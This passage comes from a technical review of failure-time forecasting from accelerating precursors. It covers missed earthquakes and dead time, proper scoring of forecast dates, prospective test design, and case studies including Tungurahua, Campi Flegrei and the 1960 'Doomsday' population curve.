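The fitted curves at Tungurahua differ in this way, with the inverse Gaussian curve above the gamma curve early on and below it near the end. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and a test would need an inverse Gaussian model with a changing CV. The explanation also can't account for the late dates before regularity began to rise.

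### How uncounted events delay the date

Suppose an analyst can count an earthquake only if it starts at least a time Δ after the last one counted. This Δ is the dead time. For random events, the average recorded gap is then the dead time plus the usual wait, Δ + 1/λ. With p = 1, 1/λ is (t_f − t)/k, so the average recorded gap is

(t_f + kΔ − t)/k

This is the original curve with the failure date moved later by kΔ. If k is 300, a dead time of 8 seconds shifts the date by 40 minutes, and 25 seconds shifts it by just over two hours. The recorded rate still follows a perfect power law, so the error would not be visible in a plot of event counts. The shift is the same at every stage, so it is negligible when the interval is a day wide but serious when three hours remain.

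*Rate-Dependent Incompleteness of Earthquake Catalogs* (Hainzl, 2016) uses a harsher rule, in which every earthquake, even a hidden one, hides any that are no larger and follow within the dead time Δ. If earthquakes occur randomly at rate r, the chance of recording one of the smallest is e^(−rΔ). The recorded rate, re^(−rΔ), peaks when the true average gap equals Δ and falls as the true rate rises further.

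Regular events behave differently, as the next table shows for earthquakes of equal size under the same rule.

| True average gap | Share recorded, random events | Share recorded, gamma with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dead times | 90% | 99.9% |
| 4 dead times | 78% | 98% |
| 2 dead times | 61% | 86% |
| 1 dead time | 37% | 43% |
| Half a dead time | 14% | 4% |

A record of regular events stays nearly complete for longer than a record of irregular ones, then deteriorates quickly. This fits the Tungurahua replays, where the forecasts were stable until about 90% of the sequence had passed and then went wrong within a few hours.

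Hainzl tested the idea on an artificial seismogram made by adding together copies of one real earthquake at different sizes. A standard automatic detector found every earthquake of magnitude 2 or more, 71% of those between 1 and 2, and 25% of those between 0 and 1. In real catalogues from California and western Bohemia, the proportion of small earthquakes appeared to drop once the rate passed about 200 a day.

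Earthquake catalogues can miss a large share of events. When *Improve the estimate of the b-value in regional catalogs* (2025) applied a constant dead time to a simulated catalogue of almost ten million earthquakes, only about a fifth remained. Dense networks also miss earthquakes. In the Chinese catalogue used by *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), the probability of complete recording at magnitude 3 and above fell as low as about 50% for short periods around strong earthquakes.

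A constant rate of loss should matter much less. Removing 5% of events at random lowers k by 5% and leaves t_f unchanged. But when Ignatieva and colleagues did this to simulated sequences, the forecast failure times were one to two hours later than with the full sequences, until about 2.5 hours before the explosion. They reason that fewer events make failure look further away, but that applies only if k is fixed, and they estimated k. A slightly wider posterior with a long late tail could explain part of the shift, and chance variation in the simulated records could explain some of the rest. The shift is small compared with the six-hour error at the end of the replay of the real data.

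### Did the volcano itself slow down?

The earthquake signals did merge, because the final gaps between earthquakes were much shorter than the shaking from a single one. Bell and colleagues compared the real seismogram with artificial ones containing overlapping earthquakes. The remaining differences suggested that the true rate also rose slightly more slowly than the power law in the last hour, but too many earthquakes were missing to be sure.

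Ignatieva and colleagues estimated the number of missing earthquakes by fitting the Poisson model up to the 200-minute cut-off, with t_f fixed at the time of the explosion, and extending the curve. The recorded total was well below the total from the extended curve. This estimate is partly circular because it assumes that the earthquake rate followed the power law up to the explosion and became infinite at that moment. If the earthquakes really slowed, or if the volcano exploded before the singularity, the method would count as missing some earthquakes that never happened.

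The recorded rate of aftershocks also often looks flat just after a large earthquake, which could be a physical effect or the result of unrecorded events. Van der Elst and Page (2023), in *a-positive*, corrected for incomplete recording after the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California and found no evidence that the rate levelled off. Missing events can therefore produce a convincing plateau. This makes the same explanation plausible at Tungurahua but doesn't establish it, because the process at a volcano is different.

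We also cannot tell from one sequence whether the models would rank the same way on others. Ignatieva and colleagues say that distinguishing the gamma and inverse Gaussian models with confidence will take more, and perhaps better, sequences.

### Stop counting in time

The simplest remedy is to stop adding events before the record deteriorates, using a rule set in advance. The table above shows that stopping when the average gap equals the dead time is too late, because more than half of the events are already going unrecorded. Stopping while the average gap is still two to four times the dead time is safer for regular events, but random events need an even earlier stop. At Tungurahua, the gaps had already shrunk to the length of the shaking by the 200-minute cut-off, which may be why the cut-off reduced the late bias without removing it.

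After the cut-off, the forecaster can still rule out times that pass without an explosion. Half an hour before the Tungurahua explosion, doing this with the gamma model would have given a mean forecast about 2.2 hours late, compared with about six hours late for the replay that kept adding merged earthquakes. The 2.2-hour figure is based on a rough normal approximation to the posterior at the cut-off.

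Another option is to raise the magnitude threshold when the rate is high. Hainzl automates this by estimating the local rate from the ten nearest events and raising the threshold until the events above it are infrequent enough to be recorded in full. This works for ordinary earthquakes because their sizes vary widely. At Tungurahua, sizes varied so little that a higher threshold would have removed either very few earthquakes or most of them.

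### Put the missing events into the model

A Poisson model can include a known dead time exactly. Under the milder rule, in which only counted events start a dead time, the likelihood is the product of the rates at the recorded events times e^(−A), where A is the area under λ(t) outside the dead times. Leaving out the dead times, when the catalogue could not have gained an event, removes the kΔ delay and takes one extra line of code.

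The dead time should come from a separate experiment. Ignatieva and colleagues suggest having analysts pick earthquakes in simulated data to measure how many they miss at each rate. A more flexible version replaces the fixed dead time with a detection probability that falls as the rate rises. *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) estimates such a probability, which also depends on magnitude, along with the parameters of a self-exciting earthquake model.

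Renewal models are harder to correct, because a missed event also resets the time since the last event. Shahzadi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling time-inhomogeneous incomplete records of point processes*, treat the number of missing events in each recorded gap as random. If j events are missing, the recorded gap is the sum of j + 1 true gaps. For gamma gaps this sum also follows a gamma distribution, with shape (j + 1)α, so the density of a recorded gap is

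the sum over j of P(j missing) × the gamma density with shape (j + 1)α

The record switches between a hidden complete state, where j is always 0, and incomplete states, where the average j can change over time. Shahzadi and colleagues applied this model to large explosive eruptions worldwide over the last 10,000 years. In the least complete state, they estimated about 44 missing eruptions per recorded gap before 7,000 years ago, falling to about six in the last 3,000 years. In an accelerating sequence, the average number of missing events per gap would have to rise towards the end.

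Missing events are hard to distinguish from irregular timing. If half the events of a gamma process with α = 4 are missing at random, the recorded gaps have the same CV as those of a complete process with α = 1.6. Shahzadi and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing α at 1, which is reasonable for eruptions from many independent volcanoes but not for regular earthquakes from one source.

They also chose the model with the second-lowest AIC, because the one with the lowest implied that the record for the last 500 years was incomplete, contrary to other evidence. The closest fit was not the most believable model at Tungurahua either.

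This problem is more dangerous in a live forecast. When the recorded rate levels off, a model that includes missing events can fit the plateau as undercounting and still forecast an imminent explosion, which is a false alarm if the volcano is calming down. This is a good reason to measure the detection probability beforehand instead of estimating it from the same few hours of data.

Existing software offers little help. *marp* (2026) describes a package that averages forecasts over several renewal models, but the package treats every gap between events as complete, so it can't account for missing events or for the time since the last event.

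### Use a second signal

Merged earthquakes are hard to count, but the shaking they cause is still easy to measure. Bell and colleagues found that the average strength of the shaking at Tungurahua followed a power law up to the explosion, even after the earthquake count had fallen below its expected trend. Forecasts from the shaking alone were much less certain until very near the end, so Bell and colleagues recommend starting with the event times and adding the shaking strength in the final hours. They had not yet combined the two in one model.

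The two signals are not independent. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, overlapping earthquakes produced an apparent power-law rise in amplitude even when every earthquake was the same size. The real pattern was easiest to explain if earthquakes grew steadily larger while their rate accelerated. Steady growth in size does not indicate a failure time, so the strength of the shaking is more useful for checking whether the true rate is still rising than as a separate forecast of t_f.

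## Scoring forecasts over many sequences

At the 200-minute cut-off, all four models' 95% intervals contained the time of the Tungurahua explosion. This is only weak evidence that the models are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 95% probability happen 95% of the time, because it comes from a single sequence. A forecaster whose "95%" intervals contain the time of the explosion only two times in three would still usually pass a test on one explosion.

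Over 20 sequences, a calibrated forecaster is easy to distinguish from the overconfident one. The calibrated forecaster would miss four or more dates less than 2% of the time, and the overconfident one about 94% of the time. Detecting a smaller fault, such as 90% coverage instead of 95%, takes well over a hundred sequences.

### How to score a date

Interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true date, is simple to calculate but easy to game. A forecaster could get 95% coverage with useless forecasts by giving a range of a thousand years for 19 sequences and a range of one second for the twentieth.

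A score is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report what they believe. Gneiting's lecture slides on forecast verification give this definition and two proper scores that suit failure dates. Both are penalties, so lower is better.

The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the actual failure time. Its sum over many sequences is the negative log-likelihood of the outcomes. If one forecaster's total is lower than another's by d, the first gave the outcomes a joint density e^d times as high.

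The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of failure by time x, and let H(x) be 0 before the actual failure and 1 afterwards. Then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

Lecture slides from CUSO, a network of Swiss universities, give an equivalent form of the CRPS: the average distance between y and a date drawn from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. The result is in days, and for a forecast that names a single date it equals the error. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the CRPS is strictly proper, so forecasters expect a worse score on average if they report anything other than their true belief.

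Suppose two forecasters both expect failure in 10 days, with normal distributions. One gives a standard deviation of 1 day and the other 5 days.

| Failure comes after | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 16 days | 18.9 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

If failure comes on day 16, the wide forecast scores better on both measures, even though both forecasts had the same central date. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS does. The narrow forecaster needs about ten perfect hits to make up for that one miss under the logarithmic score, compared with two under the CRPS. For a safety decision, the logarithmic score is probably the better guide, although one badly recorded failure time can dominate it.

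### Days or ratios

An error of five days matters much more when failure is six days away than when it is 100 days away. Scores measured in days tend to improve as failure approaches, even if the forecaster is learning nothing. In the random-date model, for example, the CRPS of a perfect forecast, measured in days, shrinks towards zero, although its typical error stays the same fraction of the time left.

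Scoring the logarithm of the remaining time avoids this problem. A forecast of 10 days when the truth is 20 has an error of ln 2, or 0.69, and so does a forecast of one hour when the truth is two. This change of scale can change which forecaster wins under the CRPS, but not under the logarithmic score, where it subtracts the logarithm of the actual remaining time from every forecaster's penalty.

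On a logarithmic scale, failure in half the forecast time counts as the same size of error as failure in twice the forecast time. The early failure is more dangerous for people living below the slope, so whoever decides how to act on the forecast has to consider the harm from a late warning separately.

### Baselines

A forecast's score is informative only when compared with the score of a simple baseline. The simplest baseline is to forecast, at every moment, that the sequence ends now. If the CRPS is computed on the logarithm of the total lifetime, measured from the start of the record, the penalty for this forecast is ln(t_f/t), which is 2.3 after 10% of the lifetime, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 after 90%. The penalty falls steadily even though the forecast uses only the elapsed time, so a method whose score improves at the same pace gains nothing from the data. This baseline can't be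 scored on the logarithm of the remaining time, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A constant hazard is a harder baseline to beat. If earlier sequences suggest an average wait of 50 days and failure is in fact 5 days away, the constant-hazard forecast has a logarithmic score of 2.4 in log remaining time. A Poisson forecast with p = 1 and k = 20 known, whose standard error is 32% of the remaining time, scores about 0.3 on average. Using the information from the events therefore makes the forecast density at the true date roughly eight times as high.

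If earlier sequences had a typical length, a better baseline is the distribution of those lengths, restricted to ones longer than the time already elapsed. Beating it shows that the forecaster learned something from the current sequence.

### Why fifty forecasts can be one trial

The 50 Tungurahua forecasts shared most of their data, and overlapping forecasts like these share their mistakes too. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time*, show how closely the mistakes can be related. Suppose an analyst assumes the exponent is χ when it is really p, and repeatedly extends a straight line through the latest values of the rate raised to the power −1/χ. Without noise, each forecast of the remaining time is then

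(χ/p) × the true remaining time

If p is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 1, every forecast gives twice the true time left. Fifty such forecasts all repeat the same error. The error seems to shrink when measured in days, but it stays at 0.69 in log remaining time.

Hao and colleagues use this regularity to correct the forecast date. They extend the line of successive forecasts until the predicted failure time equals the current time. This worked well on a few laboratory failures and one volcanic record, but all of them were complete sequences that ended in failure.

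An Oregon State University website extrapolates the inflation of Axial Seamount every day, using the average rate over the past six months, and collects the predicted dates in a histogram. Forecasts from consecutive days overlap, sharing all but about one day of data. A tall peak in the histogram therefore shows that the inflation rate held steady for a while, not that many independent forecasts agreed.

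The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each sequence, then give each sequence equal weight in the overall average. The analyst can estimate the uncertainty of that average by resampling whole sequences rather than individual forecasts.

A fair test uses forecast times that a live forecaster could identify, such as every Monday or every twentieth event. If every forecast is instead made exactly 25 days before an eruption, a forecaster who always answers "25 days" gets a perfect score. Results at a fixed time before failure, or at a fixed share of the lifetime, are useful for describing a method, but a live forecaster doesn't know when that moment has come.

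### The best possible case

Simulations can supply as many sequences as a test needs, and they show how accurate real forecasts can be at best. Bell, Naylor and Main (2013), in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes*, generated earthquake sequences from a power law, so the only error came from estimating the parameters from one random sequence. They compared several fitting methods and found that maximum likelihood gave more accurate and less biased forecast dates than the methods then in use.

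The errors were still large. For one set of parameters and sequences lasting 500 days, 95% of the sequence had passed by 25 days before the eruption. Of the forecasts made at that point with p known, 10% were more than 8 days early or late. With p unknown, 10% were more than 18 days early or late, which is nearly three-quarters of the time remaining.

Bell, Naylor and Main conclude that large uncertainty and false alarms follow from the mathematics of the curve, even when the model is exactly right. The simulations also left out errors that occur in real sequences. When they applied the methods to real earthquakes, they found systematic departures from the power law and larger forecast errors, especially close to the eruption. If someone reports much better accuracy than this for an ordinary random sequence, they must have used extra information, perhaps from a prior, a second signal or hindsight.

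### Thirty-nine sheets of paper

A laboratory can repeat the same kind of failure many times. In *Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers* (2026), Verano-Espitia, Mäkinen and colleagues ran 39 tests in which a steady load of 220 to 280 newtons slowly stretched a sheet of paper until it failed. They recorded each sheet's strain (how far it stretched) and the times when small cracks gave off bursts of sound. They made one Bayesian forecast from the strain and another from the crack times, and scored both with the CRPS on the logarithm of the lifetime.

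The strain rate of the paper samples falls at first, reaches a minimum after about 83% of the lifetime and then accelerates. Until the minimum, the strain-based forecasts scored about as badly as a forecast of immediate failure. They became dependable only when about 10% of the lifetime remained. The crack-based forecasts scored better from much earlier. In the example that Verano-Espitia and colleagues show in detail, the crack-based forecast roughly matched the true failure time after only about 10% of the lifetime.

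This is a striking result, because no acceleration is visible at that stage. The information has to come from a pattern that the researchers already knew. Earlier experiments had shown that the failure time t_f is related to t_j, the time of the jth crack, by

t_f = e^(C_j) t_j^(θ_j)

C_j and θ_j depend on a few quantities. The most influential is N, roughly the total number of cracks a sheet produces before it fails. The prior for N had a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 50.

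With the central values of the priors, the equations put the 25th crack at about a tenth of the lifetime, so a forecaster who has counted 25 cracks can multiply the elapsed time by ten to estimate the full lifetime. The crack times show whether a sheet is ageing quickly or slowly, but the estimate of how much of its life has gone comes largely from the prior on N.

Verano-Espitia and colleagues tested this dependence. Doubling the prior mean of N made the forecasts persistently late, though by less than a factor of two. Halving it made them much too early at first, and later they drifted towards predicting immediate failure. Doubling only the standard deviation widened the forecasts without moving them much. So the forecaster has to supply a value of N, but a rough one is enough. N also depends on the sensor and on how loud a burst must be to count, so the researchers suggest running a few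 preliminary tests on the same material with the same equipment, which a volcano observatory can't do.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the strain model. At every forecast time, the model resets its prior to assume that the sheet is at its minimum strain rate and has about a fifth of the elapsed time left. Early in a test, that is far too short. The data moved the forecasts later, but a prior based on the lifetimes of earlier sheets would have better matched the knowledge built into the crack model. Without a baseline forecast from those lifetimes alone, we also can't tell how much the cracks added to what the researchers knew before each test.

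The width of the crack-based forecasts is less certain than their centre. The likelihood multiplies one term for each crack, which treats the failure times implied by successive cracks as independent. But a sheet whose tenth crack is late will usually have a late eleventh, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Verano-Espitia and colleagues report the average CRPS but not how many of the 95% intervals contained the failure time, which would have shown whether the intervals are too narrow.

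### Sequences that end quietly

Many accelerations in nature stop without a failure or eruption, unlike those in a sheet of paper under constant load, which eventually breaks. The 70 rock slopes and 64 eruption sequences from earlier sections include no accelerations that stopped this way. Suppose 30 of every 100 accelerations at a volcano lead to an eruption. A method that always forecasts an eruption would look perfect if tested only on those 30, but it would be wrong about the other 70.

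Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, scored an alarm rule over the whole record of Piton de la Fournaise from 1988 to 2001, including quiet periods. The rule declared a five-day alarm whenever the number of earthquakes in the previous five days passed a threshold. Alarms were in force 20% of the time and caught 65% of the 15 eruptions. Random alarms covering the same share of time would catch 20%. More than 90% of the rule's alarms were false.

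Both results are correct, but a study limited to the days before eruptions would have found only the first. Given an alarm, an eruption was about three times as likely as usual, but still unlikely. That estimate is probably optimistic, because Grasso and Zaliapin chose the five-day settings that worked best on the same 15 eruptions.

To score a full forecast on a sequence that hasn't failed, the analyst fixes an end date c for the observations. The logarithmic penalty is −ln[1 − F(c)], where 1 − F(c) is the forecast probability of no failure by c. For the CRPS, the integral stops at c for every sequence, whether or not it failed. The end date must not depend on the outcome, because analysts who stop watching once a volcano seems calm will miss some late eruptions.

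This scoring rewards a forecaster who allows for the possibility that failure never comes. Suppose one forecaster is certain that failure will come eventually and puts 98% of the probability before c. Another gives failure only a 50% chance overall, but spreads it over the same dates in the same proportions. The second forecaster's penalty is 0.7 higher on each sequence that fails and 3.2 lower on each one that stalls, so their total penalty is lower unless more than about four in five sequences fail.

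Unfinished sequences can also help to check calibration. Slides from Massey University, in New Zealand, recommend recording F at each actual eruption time. Like the gaps in a well-fitted model, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst can pool them across volcanoes and methods. The analyst can include sequences still in progress by using the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method for handling waits that haven't ended.

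A quick check is to calculate −ln(1 − F) for each sequence and add the results, where F is the forecast probability of failure by the time the sequence failed, or by the end of the observations if it didn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total should be close to the number of failures. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten sequences a 90% chance of failing before the observations ended, and only four did. The six that didn't fail contribute 2.3 each, so the total is at least 13.8, far above four.

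### What to fix before the outcome

A prospective test needs more than a date on the forecast. Before the first forecast, the organisers should write down:

1. The rule that admits a sequence to the test, such as a threshold for the rate, so that stalled accelerations count too.
2. The target event, including how large an eruption or collapse has to be.
3. The data source, the program, the priors and the treatment of instrument failures.
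4. The forecast times.
5. The form of the forecast, which should be a full probability distribution with a stated chance that nothing happens.
6. The baseline, the score and the date on which the test ends.

Any change to the model during the test starts a new test, which must be scored separately. The main obstacle is the time needed to collect enough sequences. An observatory that records two accelerations a year would need ten years to collect 20, so a useful test will probably have to pool sequences from several volcanoes or slopes.

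### The prospective record so far

Published assessments of past forecasts are often informal. A table in the National Academies' *Volcanic Eruptions and Their Repose, Unrest, Precursors, and Timing* (2017) records whether each forecast succeeded, and the entry for Mount St. Helens in 1980 is "Yes and no". That reasonably summarizes a complicated crisis, but it can't be averaged with other entries.

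Axial Seamount has a longer public record of forecasts than most volcanoes. After the successful forecast of its 2015 eruption, Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021), in *Axial Seamount*, forecast the next one for 2022 to 2026. A later forecast of an eruption before the end of 2025 failed, as Science News reported in *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn't erupt in 2025 after all*. Chadwick (2026) then moved the date to before the end of 2026 and acknowledged "moving the goal posts again". These forecasts were prospective, based on inflation and later also on earthquakes, but nobody can score them properly without stated probabilities. The logarithmic penalty for the failed 2025 forecast would be 2.3 if it meant a 90% chance of eruption, but 0.9 if it meant 60%.

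The sealed forecasts for the same volcano are better protected against hindsight, but Lei and colleagues plan to develop the criteria for success after they publish the forecasts, which leaves room for a lenient test. They also allow documented adjustments to the model along the way. They summarize each predicted distribution by its median and quartiles, but the logarithmic score requires the full density, so the sealed files will be more useful if they include that density.

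Kīlauea could provide many more trials. In October 2026 the US Geological Survey forecast that the 56th episode in a series of lava fountains would begin between 27 October and 6 November (Big Island Video News, *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists*, 2026). Scientists had stopped trying to forecast the 55th episode because the volcano was inflating irregularly. That was sensible, but a record that leaves out the hard cases will overstate the forecasters' skill. One solution is to enter the baseline forecast whenever the scientists decline to make their own. Each window would also need a stated probability.

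Laboratories can run live tests faster. *Real-time forecasting of sample failure in laboratory rock deformation experiments* (Bell, Main and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that streams measurements from a rock press to a website, runs several models side by side and posts their forecasts before the sample breaks. It covers the system's design but not its results. At Whakaari, in New Zealand, an automated alarm system ran live for 18 months from February 2020. The volcano did not erupt during the trial, so the trial could measure false alarms but not successes.

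For rock slopes, "prospective" often describes the forecasting method rather than the test. *When is a rock slope going to fail?* presents a "prospective failure time forecast model" that automatically finds the start of an acceleration and updates its forecast as data arrive. The researchers developed and tested it on slopes that had already failed at known times, so the evidence is retrospective. They want to have it ready for the Hochvogel, an Alpine summit where a wide crack separates 200,000 to 600,000 cubic metres of rock from the stable side. That slope has not yet shown the sustained acceleration the method requires.

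Researchers studying mine waste have also relied on replays of past data. In *Forecasting the time of failure of tailings dams and Heap Leach Facilities*, Szakolczai, Piciullo and colleagues (2026) call their analysis "simulated" prospective. They used satellite radar measurements of four structures that had collapsed (three dams and a heap of ore) and one dam that had not. At each satellite pass, they applied two versions of the failure forecast method to the data available so far, producing many possible failure dates. The alert level rose as these dates converged.

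The researchers had set the alert thresholds using ten other failures and four stable slopes. The method raised an alert for all ten of those failures, along with 36 false alerts. It did much worse on the new cases. Only at Cadia, in Australia, was the highest alert active in the days leading up to the collapse, starting 12 days ahead. At the other three sites that failed, it began and ended months or more than a year too early. It never appeared at the dam that survived.

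The fall from ten out of ten to one out of four shows why a method needs testing on cases that weren't used to set it up. Even the result at Cadia relied partly on hindsight. Szakolczai and colleagues used images from before and after each collapse to outline the part that failed, then averaged the movement of points inside it. An operator watching the whole dam would not have known which points to average.

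## When the acceleration stops or the curve is wrong

Every posterior for t_f is conditional on the events continuing to follow the curve. If the acceleration stops, every date in the posterior is wrong, however wide the interval. If the curve has the wrong shape, more data can narrow the interval around a wrong date.

### A failed explosion at Tungurahua

More than two years after its 2013 explosion, Tungurahua produced another run of regular, nearly identical earthquakes. Butcher, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Drumbeat LP “Aftershocks” to a Failed Explosive Eruption at Tungurahua Volcano, Ecuador*, picked 932 of them by hand from 25 to 30 November 2015. The rate rose for ten hours, peaked at 10:00 on 25 November and fell over the next six days. There was no explosion until February 2016.

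The gamma model, fitted separately to the rise and the fall, gave a power law with p = 0.96 ± 0.51 for the rise and its mirror image with p = 0.97 ± 0.12 for the fall. The large uncertainty in the first exponent makes the close match less impressive. The fit to the rise put t_f at 12:43 on 25 November, give or take 3.8 hours. By 12:43 the earthquake rate was already 30% below its peak.

A forecaster running the model at 10:00 would therefore have predicted an explosion in the early afternoon. This reconstruction relies on hindsight, since only later data could show that the rate peaked at 10:00. Ending the record at its highest rate probably also makes the acceleration look a little steeper than it was.

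Some signs at the time pointed towards an explosion. The earthquakes were becoming more regular and slightly larger, as they had in 2013. But they grew much less than in 2013, the ground's tilt was increasing more slowly than before, and the volcano was giving off steam and gas without ash. Short pulses of similar earthquakes had also started and stopped within hours or days in October and early November. Those pulses were probably the best reason to doubt the forecast, and that evidence was available before the sequence began.

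If t_f was 12:43, the rate at noon should have been about three and a half times the rate at 10:00. Even if t_f was around 16:30, the late end of the stated range, the rate should have risen by about 40%. Instead it fell, which no value of t_f can explain. A program that can only fit rising curves would have moved its estimate of t_f later.

Butcher and colleagues think that gas built up under a plug of rock and caused an earthquake each time it broke through, and that the pressure took longer to recover as the gas supply declined. They interpret the episode as a failed explosion, but nobody knows how close the plug came to giving way.

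### Nuugaatsiaq and the customary exponent

On 17 June 2017 a landslide fell into a fjord in north-western Greenland and caused a 100-metre tsunami. *What precursors foretold Greenland’s recent 100-meter tsunami?* (Underwood, 2017) reports that the wave washed away 11 houses in the village of Nuugaatsiaq and killed four people. Poli (2018), in *Seismic signals preceding the the Nuugaatsiaq landslide (Greenland)*, searched seismic recordings for matching waveforms and found small repeating earthquakes from about 15 hours before the slide.

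A 2017 American Geophysical Union blog post used these earthquakes to illustrate the straight-line inverse-rate method, which assumes an exponent of p = 1. In *Predictability of landslide timing from quasi-periodic precursory earthquakes* (2018), Andrew Bell instead fitted a gamma model, obtained a mean exponent of 0.71, and concluded that an exponent of 1 was inconsistent with the data.

If the true exponent is 0.71, fixing p at 1 makes the predicted failure time too late. With r hours remaining, the rate grows by a fraction 0.71/r per hour. A curve with p = 1 has that growth rate when 1.41r hours remain, so matching it to the current growth rate overestimates the remaining time by 41%. Fitting the whole record gives a larger error, because the curve must also match the slower growth early on. Suppose the record starts 15 hours before failure and contains enough events for the scatter to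 average out. The best-fitting curve with p = 1 then predicts failure in 8.5 hours when five remain, and in 2.5 hours when one remains.

The error would be hard to spot on an inverse-rate plot. Between 15 hours and one hour before failure, the true inverse rate is never more than about a fifth above a straight line joining its ends, and ordinary scatter in the counts can easily hide a bend that small. Fixing p also makes the interval too narrow, because it leaves out one of the main sources of uncertainty.

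A low exponent also shortens the useful warning. If an observatory raises the alarm when the rate reaches ten times its value 15 hours before failure, it has 90 minutes left when p = 1 but only 35 minutes when p = 0.71. Bell expects only short warnings for similar landslides because more of the rise happens at the very end.

A forecaster in 2017 could have let the exponent p vary. However, p = 0.71 is at the lower edge of the 95% range of the prior that Ignatieva and colleagues used for Tungurahua, so with few events that prior would have raised the estimate of p and made the forecast date later. It would be better to use a wider prior and publish the dates for p = 0.7 and p = 1 side by side.

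### Campi Flegrei

Campi Flegrei is a volcanic caldera, a large collapsed crater, on the edge of Naples. The ground there rose by 1.70 metres in 1969–72 and by 1.85 metres in 1982–84, and the second crisis forced a partial evacuation of the town of Pozzuoli. Neither crisis ended in an eruption. The ground then sank by about a metre over 20 years and began rising again in 2005.

Bevilacqua, Patra and colleagues (2020), in *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement*, forecast a failure time from ground movement between January 2011 and March 2020. They used 11 GPS stations, leaving out three others that showed no clear acceleration. The forecast gives probabilities instead of a single date:

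| Stations | Total horizontal movement | t_f by 2025 | t_f by 2030 | t_f by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | About 30 cm | 31–36% | 59–64% | 92–94% |
| Five | About 20 cm | 6–12% | 28–40% | 74–82% |
| Two | About 10 cm | 0–0.4% | 0.2–9% | 22–63% |

The caldera should have a single failure time, but the 11 station forecasts disagree about it. Their probabilities for 2030 range from almost zero to 64%, so the uncertainty is much larger than any one station's forecast suggests.

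In Voight's relation, the rate raised to the power 1 − β falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t_f. *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues, 2018) adds random disturbances that push this quantity off the line, and a pull that brings it back. A computer simulates thousands of such paths and records when each first reaches zero.

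This allows for temporary changes in pace, but the underlying line still slopes down to zero. Bevilacqua and colleagues exclude the parameter values for which t_f would be infinite. The probabilities in the table are therefore conditional on failure eventually happening.

The 2020 forecast extrapolates the trend. Its main stated caveats are that later data could show the rise slowing or speeding up, and that reading t_f as an eruption date is "speculative". A companion abstract, *The Failure Forecast Method applied to the GPS and seismic data*, repeats these caveats and adds earthquake data, which showed a similar acceleration.

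Campi Flegrei had not erupted by the start of December 2026. This is only weak support for the forecast, but it doesn't refute it, since even the station with the highest probability of early failure had a 64% chance that t_f would fall after 2025. That station's original probability of failure by 2030 was also 64%. If nothing else had changed, the absence of failure by the end of 2025 would lower it to (64 − 36)/(100 − 36), or 44%.

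The trend has changed since 2020. Osservatorio Vesuviano's weekly bulletin of 1 December, *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), reports that the ground at one central station has risen about 34 centimetres since January 2025. That is far faster than the rise of about 70 centimetres in the 15 years to 2020. But the uplift has averaged about 10 millimetres a month since early February 2026, and the figures imply about 18 a month over the previous 13 months. These are vertical movements, so they don't test the horizontal forecast directly, but they look more like a surge followed by a slowdown than a steady approach to a singularity.

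Unrest at the caldera has continued despite the slowdown. An earthquake of magnitude 4.7 struck on 31 July 2026, stronger than any in the crises of the 1970s and 1980s. The observatory recorded 102 earthquakes in the last full week of November but still saw nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date from a hyperbolic curve has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

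N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is a power-law acceleration with population in place of the event rate. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population improves living conditions and grows faster per person. The fit put the singularity at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, a range that includes 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

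The ± 5.5 years is only the uncertainty of fitting this curve to those estimates. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking error could not show whether the curve would last another 66 years, even though it looked like growing reliability.

The table shows when the curve stopped fitting. Population is in billions at mid-year, and the growth the curve requires is 0.99 divided by the years remaining.

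| Year | Curve | Actual population | Growth required | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% | 0.9% |

Population growth fell below the rate the curve predicted in the 1970s, but the population stayed close to the curve until the 1990s. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just as the forecast came out. Rapid growth in that decade had put the population ahead of the curve, and slower growth took about 20 years to erase that lead. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began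 to lose accuracy around 1993.

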